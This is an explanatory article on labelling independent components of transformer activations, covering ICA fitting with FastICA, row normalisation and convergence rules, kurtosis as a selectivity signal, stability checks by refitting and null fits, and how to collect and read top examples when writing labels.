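# Labelling the independent components of a transformer's activations across the tokens of a passage

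## What an independent component of a transformer is

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering separate signals from mixtures. For example, when several people talk at once in a room, ICA reconstructs the individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. When researchers apply ICA to the internal activity of a language model, they get a set of directions, called components, with at most a few thousand per layer. Many components respond to something a reader can recognise in text, such as the word "after", a bibliographic reference or talk about video games. Labelling a component means saying in a few words what it responds to.

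### Activations, directions and scores

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer then computes a further vector for every token position, partly from what stands at earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there:

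$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{output of layer } \ell+1.$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it.

An activation is the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so a ten-token sentence yields 120 activations of 768 numbers each. In models like this, an activation depends only on the token and the text before it. The activation for the word "bank" therefore varies with the preceding text, even though its embedding is always the same.

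There is good reason to expect that the 768 coordinates don't each stand for something. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically with completely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if the coordinates are arbitrary, anything the model represents will be spread over all $d$ of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude on each. For GPT-2 Small that is about 1/28.

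The same paper is mostly about coordinates that sometimes take extreme values, which should not happen if all coordinates are alike. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step inside each layer and the rounding of numbers as causes. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. When they trained a model with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the model performed just as well, so it does not seem to need them.

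The alternative is to look at directions. A direction is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and the score of an activation on that direction is the weighted sum of its coordinates, measured from their average:

$$s = w_1(x_1-\mu_1) + w_2(x_2-\mu_2) + \dots + w_d(x_d-\mu_d).$$

Geometrically, the score is the projection of the activation onto the direction. For example, in a stream with only three coordinates, a direction might have weights (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation that differs from the average by (2, −1, 3) then has a score of 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6, while one that differs by (−1, 4, 0.5) has a score of −0.2. The first activation contains much of the direction and the second almost none, although the second has the largest single coordinate. Infinitely many directions exist, and most are as uninformative as the coordinates, so the method needs a rule for choosing informative ones.

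### Looking for the least Gaussian directions

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces ICA with the example of two people speaking at once while two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights that depend on the distances between the microphones and the speakers. To recover the voices, it is enough to assume that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one at a given instant carries no information about the value of the other.

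This works because of the central limit theorem, which states that sums of independent quantities tend towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. A mixture of two voices will therefore usually look more Gaussian than either voice alone. ICA searches the weighted sums of the recordings for those that look least Gaussian, because each of these contains only a single voice. The search would fail if the sources were themselves Gaussian, since two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud in which no direction stands out. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, calls the assumption of non-Gaussianity the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate methods.

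In a transformer, the coordinates of the residual stream correspond to the microphones and the token positions to the instants. The voices are the properties of the text that the model represents. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) expect non-Gaussian directions to be the interesting ones because a direction worth labelling should be selective, with scores near zero on most tokens and large scores on a few. Such a distribution has heavy tails. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, measures how heavy they are. A yes-or-no signal that is "on" for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 995. Liu and Han report 298 for a component in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that responds to the word "after", whereas randomly chosen directions stay close to Gaussian.

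The analogy with voices is loose because strangers at a party speak independently, or nearly so, while properties of text are often correlated. For example, a passage that mentions deposits is more likely than most to mention a bank. ICA returns the directions that come closest to independence, but these may not match the units in which the model computes, if it has such units. High kurtosis in the fitted components is not evidence that they match, because the fitting procedure selects for non-Gaussianity.

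The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that multiplying a component by −1 and reversing the signs of its weights leaves the mixture unchanged. "After" could therefore get large positive or large negative scores, depending on the fit, and in Liu and Han's fit it gets negative ones. The positive and negative sides of a component can also respond to unrelated things, in which case each side needs its own label.

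Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and better-known method, first takes the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly takes the direction of greatest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with those already chosen. High variance is a poor sign of selectivity, since a direction that responds to one token in a thousand may add very little to the total variance. The standard ICA algorithm begins with PCA, rescales the resulting directions to equal variance, and then looks for the rotation that makes them least Gaussian. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, give an example of the rotation's effect. The vectors for "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of 0.485, which rotation cannot change. After ICA, 0.296 of this comes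 from a single direction whose top words relate to the spectrum, whereas after PCA alone it is the sum of many small contributions with no obvious meaning.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is currently the dominant tool for this kind of work. It is a small neural network that someone trains to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training minimises

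$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $c$ holds the coefficients of the dictionary entries. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. The dictionary can have far more entries than the stream has coordinates. The motive for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which it can afford if each feature is rarely active. Standard ICA has no room for that, since it yields at most $d$ components. An SAE feature is also never negative and is exactly zero on most tokens, while an ICA component has a signed score on every token. In return ICA is much cheaper. Liu and Han fitted each layer on one million activations; for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they cite 4 to 16 billion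 training tokens per SAE.

### From word embeddings to language models

ICA was used on language before the current interest in transformers. Much of that work concerned word embeddings, which give each word in the vocabulary one vector regardless of context. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional embeddings with word2vec, extracted 512 components, and interpreted components by looking at the words with the most extreme scores. In embeddings of fiction, one component had "rumble", "booming" and "roar" at the top, and another had "cats", "predators" and "rats". The words with the largest product of the two scores included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

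To measure interpretability, Musil and Mareček used the word intruder test, which came from research on topic models. An annotator sees five words, four of which are the most extreme on one side of a component, while the fifth is an intruder from near the top of a different component. If the four have something in common, the annotator should be able to spot the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three annotators found the intruder in 42% of cases for the ICA components and in 31% for the original word2vec coordinates.

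The 42% result is better than it sounds, because the test covered both sides of every component and usually only one side was meaningful. Musil and Mareček put the realistic ceiling at around 50%. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also gave the test to GPT-3.5, which identified the intruder for 467 of the 1,024 sides with ICA, 292 with word2vec and 274 with PCA. They warn that ICA returns as many components as the analyst requests, so if the data contain fewer real sources, some components will hold only noise. This applies equally to transformers.

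Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, showed that a few components can describe much of a word's meaning. They named each component after its top word, making "ferrari" roughly [cars] + [italian] and "kurosawa" roughly [film] + [japanese]. They then fitted ICA separately to embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, and found matching components across the languages, such as first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. English components also matched components of BERT, a transformer whose vectors, unlike those embeddings, depend on context.

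The word "universal" in that title calls for some caution, because Yamagiwa and colleagues paired the components by correlation after computing them, and their heat maps show the 100 best-matching ones out of 300. The comparison with PCA is more persuasive, since PCA directions matched in the same way lined up much less well. The later paper by the same three researchers extended the comparison to five models, among them the transformers GPT-2 and Pythia, and found over 100 components common to all five, but PCA again gave no counterpart. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) addresses a further problem, which is that the algorithm starts from a random point, so two runs on the same data can give different components. Its solution is to repeat the fit many times, cluster the results and trust the components that recur.

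When SAEs arrived, ICA became a baseline for them. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE features with ICA, PCA, random directions and single coordinates. The SAE features did better on average, though not by much in the later layers. ICA converged so slowly that they gave it less data than the SAEs. Liu and Han, writing in June 2026, argue that the comparison underestimated ICA because it used an off-the-shelf program that works poorly on transformer activations, and because nobody had built the tools to inspect its output. They wrote a faster, more stable version, ran it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and had people label the components.

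Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, applied ICA to models that accept images, using the activations at positions that stand for patches of an image. They found components for broccoli, zebras, the upper left of the image, and black regions.

"Component" here always means a direction of this sort, not a part of the transformer such as an attention head. A separate line of research uses ICA to sort neurons into groups that are active together, by analogy with brain scans. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that switching off certain groups, typically under 2% of the neurons, badly damaged a model. Later papers use such groups to decide which parts of a model to keep when shrinking it (*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*,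 2025) or to detect that one model derives from another (*FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). These papers interpret sets of neurons, not directions in the residual stream.

### The labelling problem

Components of word embeddings are fairly easy to label. Each word has one score per component, so one can list the highest-scoring words and look for what they share. In a transformer, the score changes from token to token and from sentence to sentence, so a list of the highest-scoring tokens can be misleading.

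Suppose a component peaks at the word "bank" in a sentence about a woman who stops at the bank and waits in line to deposit a check and withdraw some cash. If it detects the word "bank", it should respond just as strongly to the bank of a river. If it responds to finance in general, its score should stay high at "deposit", "check" and "cash" but be low for the riverbank. If it responds to a construction that runs through the whole sentence, going to a place in order to do something there, it should also respond when someone arrives at a library to study.

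The peak is compatible with all three labels. Choosing between them requires the component's scores on the rest of the sentence and on other sentences, and an account of which words the model has processed by that point. The deposit and the cash are mentioned only after "bank", so a financial component that is already active at "bank" can be responding only to that word and the few words before it.

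## Fitting the components and deciding which are worth labelling

Some of the components ICA returns may contain only noise, so before labelling one, such as the component that peaks at "bank", it helps to know how the fit produced it and which checks it has passed.

### Collecting the activations

The fit starts from a table of activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. Liu and Han took their text from Pile-10k, a set of 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection. They cut each document to at most 1,024 tokens and recorded the model's activations at one million randomly sampled positions. They did this for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and fitted each layer separately.

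The model processed each document before they sampled from it, so every activation has its true left context. The activations would lack that context if they had run the model on single words.

Liu and Han also fitted ICA to the token embeddings. In that case the table has one row for each entry in the model's vocabulary, which gives 50,257 rows for GPT-2 Small, 256,000 for Gemma and 248,320 for Qwen. Each entry counts once, however common the token is in real text. A component can therefore respond to few vocabulary entries but to a large share of the tokens in real text, for example if one of those entries is "the".

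### Centring, whitening and rotating

Centring subtracts the average activation $\mu$ from every row. Whitening then multiplies the result by a matrix $K$ that makes the new coordinates uncorrelated and gives each of them a variance of 1:

$$z = K(x-\mu).$$

In practice, $K$ comes from PCA. If the activations have a standard deviation of 50 along one principal direction and 0.5 along another, whitening divides the first coordinate by 50 and the second by 0.5, so the two then count equally.

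After this step, PCA can no longer distinguish between directions, because the variance is 1 in all of them. The directions still differ in the shape of their distributions, such as skewness and tail weight. Yamagiwa and colleagues emphasise that ICA's components come entirely from these remaining differences.

The last step is a rotation $W$, which turns the whitened activation into scores, $s = Wz$. Liu and Han write the objective as

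$$\max_{WW^\top=I}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}G(s_{ij}),\qquad G(s)=\log\cosh s,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of components and $s_{ij}$ the score of component $j$ on token $i$. The function $\log\cosh s$ is close to $s^2/2$ for small scores and to $|s|-0.69$ for large ones. A score of 30 therefore contributes about 13 times as much as a score of 3. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so there the factor would be 10,000, and a handful of freak tokens could decide the whole fit. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, give this sensitivity to outliers as the reason why practitioners prefer functions like log-cosh.

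The "max" in the formula is a little misleading. For scores with a variance of 1, the average of log-cosh is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, about 0.098 for a signal that is on for 1% of tokens, and about 0.434 for one that is +1 on half the tokens and −1 on the other half. Selective components thus have low values, and literally maximising the average would favour components unlike the selective ones Liu and Han want. This causes no problem in practice, because the algorithm they use stops at both maxima and minima. However, some components can therefore have lighter tails than a Gaussian. One of the GPT-2 components that Liu and Han sampled at random has an excess kurtosis of −1.1, and the annotators could not find a label for it.

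The algorithm is FastICA, which Hyvärinen published in 1999. It starts from a random direction $w$ and repeats the update

$$\tilde w = \mathbb{E}\big[z\tanh(w\cdot z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[1-\tanh^2(w\cdot z)\big]\,w,\qquad w\leftarrow\tilde w/\|\tilde w\|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens. Here tanh is the derivative of log-cosh, and $1-\tanh^2$ is the derivative of tanh. The first term is an average of the activations in which tokens with large positive scores count with a weight near +1, those with large negative scores with a weight near −1, and the rest with something in between. The second term subtracts a multiple of the old direction, which makes the method converge much faster than ordinary gradient ascent.

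Liu and Han find many components at once with the parallel version, which updates all the rows of $W$ together and then makes them perpendicular again by replacing $W$ with $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$. Without this correction, several rows could converge to the same direction.

On perfectly Gaussian data the two terms of the update cancel for every $w$. With a finite sample they leave a small random remainder, which the division by $\|\tilde w\|$ rescales to length 1. FastICA therefore produces a full set of directions even from pure noise, and the directions alone do not show whether they reflect structure in the data or only noise.

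For a selective component, the second term of the update is larger than the first, so $w$ changes sign at every step but stays on the same line. *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions* (2014) counts this as convergence, because $w$ and $-w$ separate the source equally well.

### What the method leaves open

The data fix neither the sign nor the scale of a source, since doubling a source and halving its weights in the mixture, like flipping the signs of both, gives the same activations. FastICA sets the scale by giving each component's scores a variance of 1, so the labeller can read a score as a number of standard deviations. Liu and Han recorded a score of −22.4 on the word "after" in one test sentence. By Chebyshev's inequality, scores that far from zero can occur on at most $1/22.4^2$ of the fitting tokens, or about 0.2%.

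The order of the components is also arbitrary. Component 192 in one fit has no special relation to component 192 in another fit or another layer, so a label applies only to the fit it was made for and needs to be kept with that fit.

ICA can also identify at most one Gaussian source, which it finds as the direction left over after it has found all the others. If there are two, it returns an arbitrary pair of directions within their plane. Finally, only $d$ perpendicular directions fit into $d$ dimensions, so GPT-2 Small can have at most 768 components per layer. *Future projects*, a list on Liu and Han's project site, suggests exceeding this limit by fitting ICA to several kinds of text and pooling the results.

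### Reading a component and writing it

Whitening and rotation combine into a single matrix, $R = WK$, which Liu and Han call the reading map. Each row of $R$ contains the weights that turn an activation into one component's score. The writing map, $D = R^{\dagger}$, is the pseudoinverse of the reading map and turns scores into activations. Each column of $D$ is the vector that one unit of a component's score adds to the activation.

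The direction a component adds to the activation generally differs from the direction used to read its score. Suppose that each unit of component A adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of component B adds (1, 1). A token that scores 2 on A and 3 on B then has the activation (5, 3), measured from the average. The first coordinate is not A's score, because B also contributes to it. The weights (1, −1) recover A's score, since 5 − 3 = 2, and they point 45 degrees away from the direction A adds.

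Finding top examples and plotting traces require the reading map, $R$. The writing map, $D$, is for changing activations and for comparing components with the directions that an SAE adds to its reconstruction. If there are as many components as coordinates, $D$ is the ordinary inverse of $R$ and the scores contain all the information in the centred activation. With fewer components, rebuilding the activation from the scores loses the part outside the components' span.

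### Getting the fit to converge

FastICA stops when its component directions barely change from one iteration to the next. The usual measure of change is one minus the absolute cosine between a component's old and new directions. Liu and Han use a threshold of $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8 degrees. The standard rule requires every component to be below the threshold. When Liu and Han ran FastICA on a million unmodified activations per layer of GPT-2 Small, only 2 of the 12 layers met this rule within the iteration limit.

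Their first remedy is row normalisation, which divides each activation by its own length before centring. Transformers produce a few activations that are far longer than the rest, and these can dominate both the whitening matrix and the search. The price is that the components can no longer reflect an activation's length. Anyone who applies the fit to new text has to repeat the division, so the full formula for the scores becomes

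$$s = R\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}-\mu\right).$$

Liu and Han's second change is to the stopping rule. They accept a layer if at least 95% of its components are below the threshold, even if the rest keep oscillating. In a GPT-2 layer with 768 components, this allows up to 38 to be still oscillating. They keep these components but flag them as unstable, and avoid using them as primary evidence for claims that depend on convergence.

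If a layer fails even the relaxed rule, they halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16. The table gives the number of accepted GPT-2 layers out of 12 before any halving, with the total number of iterations in brackets.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule allowed | Normalised, 95% rule allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) |
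| 3,000 | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) |
| 10,000 | 2 (3,499) | 6 (3,206) | 4 (3,383) | 6 (3,206) |
| 100,000 | 7 (3,224) | 7 (3,055) | 9 (3,010) | 9 (2,710) |
| 1,000,000 | 2 (3,492) | 8 (3,107) | 6 (2,954) | 10 (2,741) |

The main result is in the last row, where the number of accepted layers rises from 2 to 10 and the iterations fall from 3,492 to 2,741. Normalisation alone accounts for most of these changes. But under the strict rule, the number of layers accepted from the raw fits goes from 2 to 7 and back to 2 as the sample grows from 10,000 to a million tokens, which is hard to explain without a good deal of chance. At 100,000 tokens, normalisation made no difference to the number of accepted layers. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, although normalisation never did worse.

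Convergence shows only that the algorithm has finished. In the first row, normalised fits on just 1,000 tokens converged in 9 layers, while fits on a million tokens met the same strict rule in 8. A thousand points in 768 dimensions are far too few to establish which directions are unusual, but FastICA can still converge on directions that fit chance patterns in a small sample. An analyst should set aside components that fail to converge, but those that do converge still need other checks.

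Halving the component count can also make FastICA miss rarely active components. When asked for $m$ components, the standard implementation keeps only the $m$ principal directions with the most variance and discards the rest before the search begins. Rarely active components add little variance, so they can be lost at this step, as they can in PCA. This probably affected Gemma 2 2B a good deal. The model has 2,304 coordinates, but none of the residual-stream components that Liu and Han sampled at random is numbered above 890, which would be very unlikely if they had fitted most layers at full size.

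In later releases Liu and Han no longer reduce the number of components. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the documentation of a newer GPT-2 fit, lists 768 components for each of the 12 layers, fitted on all 5,468,216 available tokens. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components for each of 26 layers, fitted on one million tokens. Every GPT-2 layer was fitted for exactly 20 iterations and every Gemma layer for exactly 50, which looks like a fixed limit. The earlier GPT-2 fits took more than 200 iterations per layer on average. Neither document gives convergence flags, so it is worth running a few more iterations before labelling these components to see which ones change.

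### What kurtosis rewards

The simplest component to analyse is one that is 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the others. Its variance is $p(1-p)$ and its fourth central moment is $p(1-p)\,[1-3p(1-p)]$. Dividing the second by the square of the first and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa=\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

At $p=0.01$ this is about 95, and at $p=0.1$ it is 5.1. It reaches zero at about $p=0.21$ and falls to −2 at $p=0.5$.

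High kurtosis is therefore largely a sign of rarity. A direction that perfectly separated past-tense passages from all others would have the same excess kurtosis as Gaussian noise if it were on for 21% of tokens. Log-cosh also fails to distinguish such a direction from Gaussian noise when it is on for about 22.5% of tokens. When something is true of roughly a fifth of all text, giving it a separate component barely improves ICA's objective, so we can't tell from a missing component whether the model represents it. Real components have graded scores and some noise, so the exact percentages will differ, but the tendency is the same.

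Kurtosis also doesn't depend on where the active tokens are, and neither does the objective of the fit. Both are averages over rows, so FastICA would find the same components if the million rows were shuffled. Suppose one component is on for a single run of 1,000 tokens in a text of 100,000, and another is on for 1,000 tokens scattered through the same text. The first might respond to a topic and the second to a word, but both have a kurtosis of 95. Telling them apart requires looking at the scores in their original order.

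A component that responds to only one document can have a very high kurtosis. In the GPT-2 fit on 5,468,216 tokens, a component that was on throughout one 1,024-token document and nowhere else would have an excess kurtosis above 5,000, compared with 298 for the "after" component. It would look exceptionally selective but might reflect only one author's formatting. Liu and Han sampled a Qwen component with a kurtosis of 184 that appeared to respond to a memorised string in a code snippet, and the annotators had little confidence in its label.

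### Comparing kurtosis with other directions

To show that the fitted components are unusual, Liu and Han compared their kurtosis with that of 32,768 random directions per layer and of the directions in public SAEs for the same models. They projected the same kind of row-normalised activations onto all three sets. In all three models, kurtosis was close to zero for the random directions, clearly higher for the SAE directions, and highest for the ICA components. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly found that the ICA directions of word embeddings were far less Gaussian than PCA directions or the original coordinates.

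Comparing the fitted components with random directions is a useful test of the software, because the fit would have failed if the two looked no different. The comparison is weaker evidence about the model, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and the random directions were chosen without that search.

The comparison with SAEs also favours ICA, because Liu and Han used reading directions for ICA but decoder directions, which an SAE writes with, for the SAEs. As in the example with components A and B, projecting onto a writing direction picks up contributions from everything that overlaps with it, and a sum of many contributions looks more Gaussian. Using an SAE's own reading directions, or its feature activations, would be fairer. The raised kurtosis of SAE directions is still informative, since SAEs aren't trained for it, although their training does encourage rarely active features,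 which also tends to raise kurtosis.

Kurtosis is more useful for deciding which components to label first. Liu and Han drew 150 converged components at random, 50 from each model, and had annotators label the dominant side of each. Ten of the 150 had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators labelled one of these ten with confidence and gave the other nine either a low-confidence label or none. Only six of the remaining 140 had a low-confidence label or none. Ten components is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to justify starting with components that have higher kurtosis.

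Analysts should not rank components strictly by kurtosis. One of the six exceptions was a Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 that responded to apostrophes in a pattern nobody could describe. Some components with much lower kurtosis did receive clear labels, such as "accusation of bad behavior" (4.3) and "immigration policy discussion" (6.3). Components with high kurtosis also tend to depend on little context, so an analyst who labelled only the highest-ranked ones would mostly get labels for words and punctuation marks.

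### Fitting again

If a component reflects something stable in the activations, repeating the fit should recover it, but it may not for several reasons. *A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* (2011), a brain-imaging paper, points out that the proof of uniqueness holds only if independent sources generated the data. For text, that assumption is at best approximately true. The finite sample and the random starting point also add variation.

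The check that takes the least compute is to repeat the fit with only the random starting point changed. For two fits $W$ and $W'$ on the same whitened activations, the correlation between the scores of component $i$ in the first and component $j$ in the second is the dot product of rows $w_i$ and $w'_j$. The matrix product $WW'^\top$ therefore compares every component of the first fit with every component of the second. The largest absolute value in each row gives that component's best match. Two unrelated sets of 768 directions would give best matches of about 0.12 by chance, so a correlation of 0.95 is convincing and one of 0.2 is not.

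With more than two fits, clustering is more practical. ICASSO is a software package for this purpose, which Himberg and colleagues described in a 2004 paper. According to *Using Independent Component Analysis to detect exoplanet reflection spectrum from composite spectra* (2019), it runs FastICA many times, groups the resulting components by the absolute correlation between them, and takes the most central member of each group as the final estimate. A compact group that is well separated from the others indicates a reliable component. The stability index puts a number on this:

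$$I(C)=\text{average }|r|\text{ within }C\;-\;\text{average }|r|\text{ between }C\text{ and the rest}.$$

The runs can differ in their starting points or in their data. Resampling the data is the stricter test, since it also reveals components that depend on a few unusual tokens. With text, one should resample whole documents, because tokens from the same document are too similar to count as separate evidence. *Quantifying the strength of structural connectivity underlying functional brain networks* (2017) subtracts the similarity expected by chance, giving an index where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means highly reproducible.

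The number of components can also affect stability. *Investigation of the Effect of Bars on the Properties of Spiral Galaxies* (2021) computed the stability index for every count from 2 to 40 and found that average stability fell as the count rose. Language-model fits use hundreds or thousands of components, so stability in a small fit may not carry over to a large one.

There is little evidence on refitting for language models. Liu and Han report no refits from other starting points. They reduce the number of components where a layer fails to converge, but they don't compare the components before and after. The closest positive result is in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), which repeated ICA from eight starting points on four text-embedding models and found high stability on average. Those models are transformers, but the study fitted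 ICA to one vector per text, not to the token-by-token activations inside a model like GPT-2.

Kitano and colleagues varied the number of components and the random seed inside a language model, though on image patches. Their main analysis extracted 740 components per layer, one for each image in the sample. For one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, they repeated it with 265 and 74 components, and they ran the 74-component version with five random seeds. They then measured the percentage of components in each layer that responded mainly to one type of object or to one region of the image. The percentages depended on the number of components but were similar across seeds. In every version, object components were more common in shallow layers and position components in deep ones.

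This supports claims about layers, but not about the labels of individual components. The share of components that respond to objects could stay the same even if a new fit replaced the broccoli component with one for umbrellas. Kitano and colleagues note that individual components may change from fit to fit, but they don't report how many did.

The test with five seeds was also easy. The 740 images gave about 196,000 image tokens, which is a lot for 74 components but much less for 740. In the main analysis, some layers also never converged, even with up to 10,000 iterations. For those layers, Kitano and colleagues used the solution from the iteration at which the directions changed least.

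Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction hidden in otherwise Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions. Any efficient algorithm needs at least about $d^2$. In their simulations with $d^2$ samples, FastICA returned a direction no closer to the hidden one than a random direction would be.

For GPT-2 Small, $d^2$ is about 590,000 and $d^4$ is about 350 billion, so one million tokens is just above the first figure and far below the second. For Gemma 2 2B, $d^2$ is 5.3 million, so a full-size fit on a million tokens falls short even of $d^2$. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the results describe how the requirement grows with $d$ without fixing the constants, and the simulations used a weak hidden signal that took only the values +1 and −1 before noise was added. On patches of photographs, which are strongly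 non-Gaussian, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovered a direction with about $d^2$ samples. A component like the one for "after" should therefore be recovered reliably. Components with low kurtosis in wide models are more doubtful, and the obvious test for them is a refit on fresh data.

Refitting on a different kind of text would show which components depend on the Pile, and *Future projects* lists this as still to do. Hugging Face, where Liu publishes the fits, also has one for Qwen 3.5 2B whose name refers to UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. The fit's name lacks the word "base", so it may belong to the chat version of the model. If so, comparing it with the Pile-10k fit would mix the effect of the text with that of the additional training.

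### Fitting noise and untrained models

A null fit applies the same procedure to data with nothing to find. The natural choice is Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Since whitening removes the covariance, it is enough to draw $n$ vectors of $m$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and run FastICA on them. One fit can be used for every layer with the same number of tokens and components, so the check takes little compute.

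A null fit provides a comparison that random directions cannot, because it includes the search. The search can find high kurtosis even in pure noise. In $n$ samples of whitened Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions, a direction that points straight at one sample gives that sample a score of about $\sqrt d$. The fourth power of this score alone adds about $d^2/n$ to the kurtosis. For GPT-2 Small, this is about 590 with 1,000 tokens, twice the kurtosis of the component for "after", and 0.6 with a million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B at full size, it is 5.3 with a million tokens.

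FastICA with log-cosh would not normally choose such a direction, because log-cosh gives little weight to a single extreme score. An actual null fit might therefore produce considerably lower values than these. But they will not be zero, and only running the fit can show whether a component with a kurtosis of 0.5 or 1 is above the noise. Liu and Han do not report a null fit of this kind. Most of their components have such high kurtosis that it would hardly affect the choice to label them, but it could affect that choice for the weakest ones.

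The other useful null is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations are not Gaussian, because they depend on which token is present, and some tokens are much more common than others. A direction that responds to "after" might well appear in its first layer, because "after" has its own random embedding and occurs often enough for FastICA to pick it out. If so, the label "after" on the corresponding component in the trained GPT-2 would correctly describe when the score is high, but we could infer little from it about what the model has learned.

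Components for topics and constructions, such as video games or going somewhere to do something, should be much harder to obtain from random weights. Liu and Han don't report a fit to an untrained model either. Such a fit would be most informative in the early layers, where many of their most confident labels are single words.

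## Gathering examples and writing a first label

Once a component has passed these checks, the analyst needs a description that separates its high-scoring tokens from the rest. Liu and Han do this by hand. They pick one side of the component, read its top examples, look at weaker examples if the pattern is unclear, and write a short label. They also record how confident they are in the label and what type of pattern it describes.

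### Choosing a side

Log-cosh has the same value for a score of 10 as for a score of −10, so the fit doesn't make the tokens at one end of a component resemble those at the other. Suppose a component had large positive scores on semicolons and large negative scores on the names of hospitals. A list sorted by absolute score would mix the two, and the analyst would look for a common theme that doesn't exist. So the positive and negative ends each need their own list of examples and their own label.

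Liu and Han call the side with the largest absolute score the dominant one. This rule is convenient, but a single outlier token can decide the result. If a component reaches +25 in one odd document and −20 on hundreds of ordinary tokens, the positive side counts as dominant, although the negative side would be much easier to describe. It is safer to count the tokens beyond some threshold on each side. The largest of a million draws from a standard Gaussian is usually a little under 5, so 5 is a reasonable threshold for a fit on a million tokens. If no token on a side passes it, that side's top examples are no more extreme than Gaussian noise would produce.

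### Collecting the top examples

The analyst then sorts the tokens by score on the chosen side and reads the highest-scoring ones in context. To prepare examples of SAE features for labelling, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) removes duplicate snippets, keeps up to 12, and shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. It uses one kind of bracket to mark the peak token and another to mark any run of neighbouring tokens that reach at least 60% of the peak, so a reader can see whether the peak is isolated. Removing duplicates matters because web pages and code contain a lot of boilerplate, and twelve copies of one licence notice are no more informative than a single copy.

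The text after the target token helps a person understand the passage, but in models like GPT-2 it cannot have affected the score. Liu and Han give an example from a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, the last time for a bank of earth beside a river. The text just before that last use describes a bank with counters, accounts and vaults, followed by "then a". Financial components are among the five strongest at that token in several layers of GPT-2, which looks like a mistake only to someone who has read the text that follows. One remedy is to hide the text after the target on a first reading.

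How much text to show before the target depends on the component. Liu and Han first measure how many preceding tokens each component needs. A fixed window can cut off the cause of a high score, for example if a component responds to a section header that repeats one from a page earlier.

### Largest score and highest rank

One way to find examples of a component is to sort all tokens by their score on it. Another is to start from a passage and list the strongest components at each token, as Liu and Han's browser-based explorer does. The two methods can give different results. In one of Liu and Han's test sentences, the "after" component scored −1.0 on "when" and ranked 18th at that token. In another, it scored +1.5 on "through" but ranked only 21st, because more of the other components were active there.

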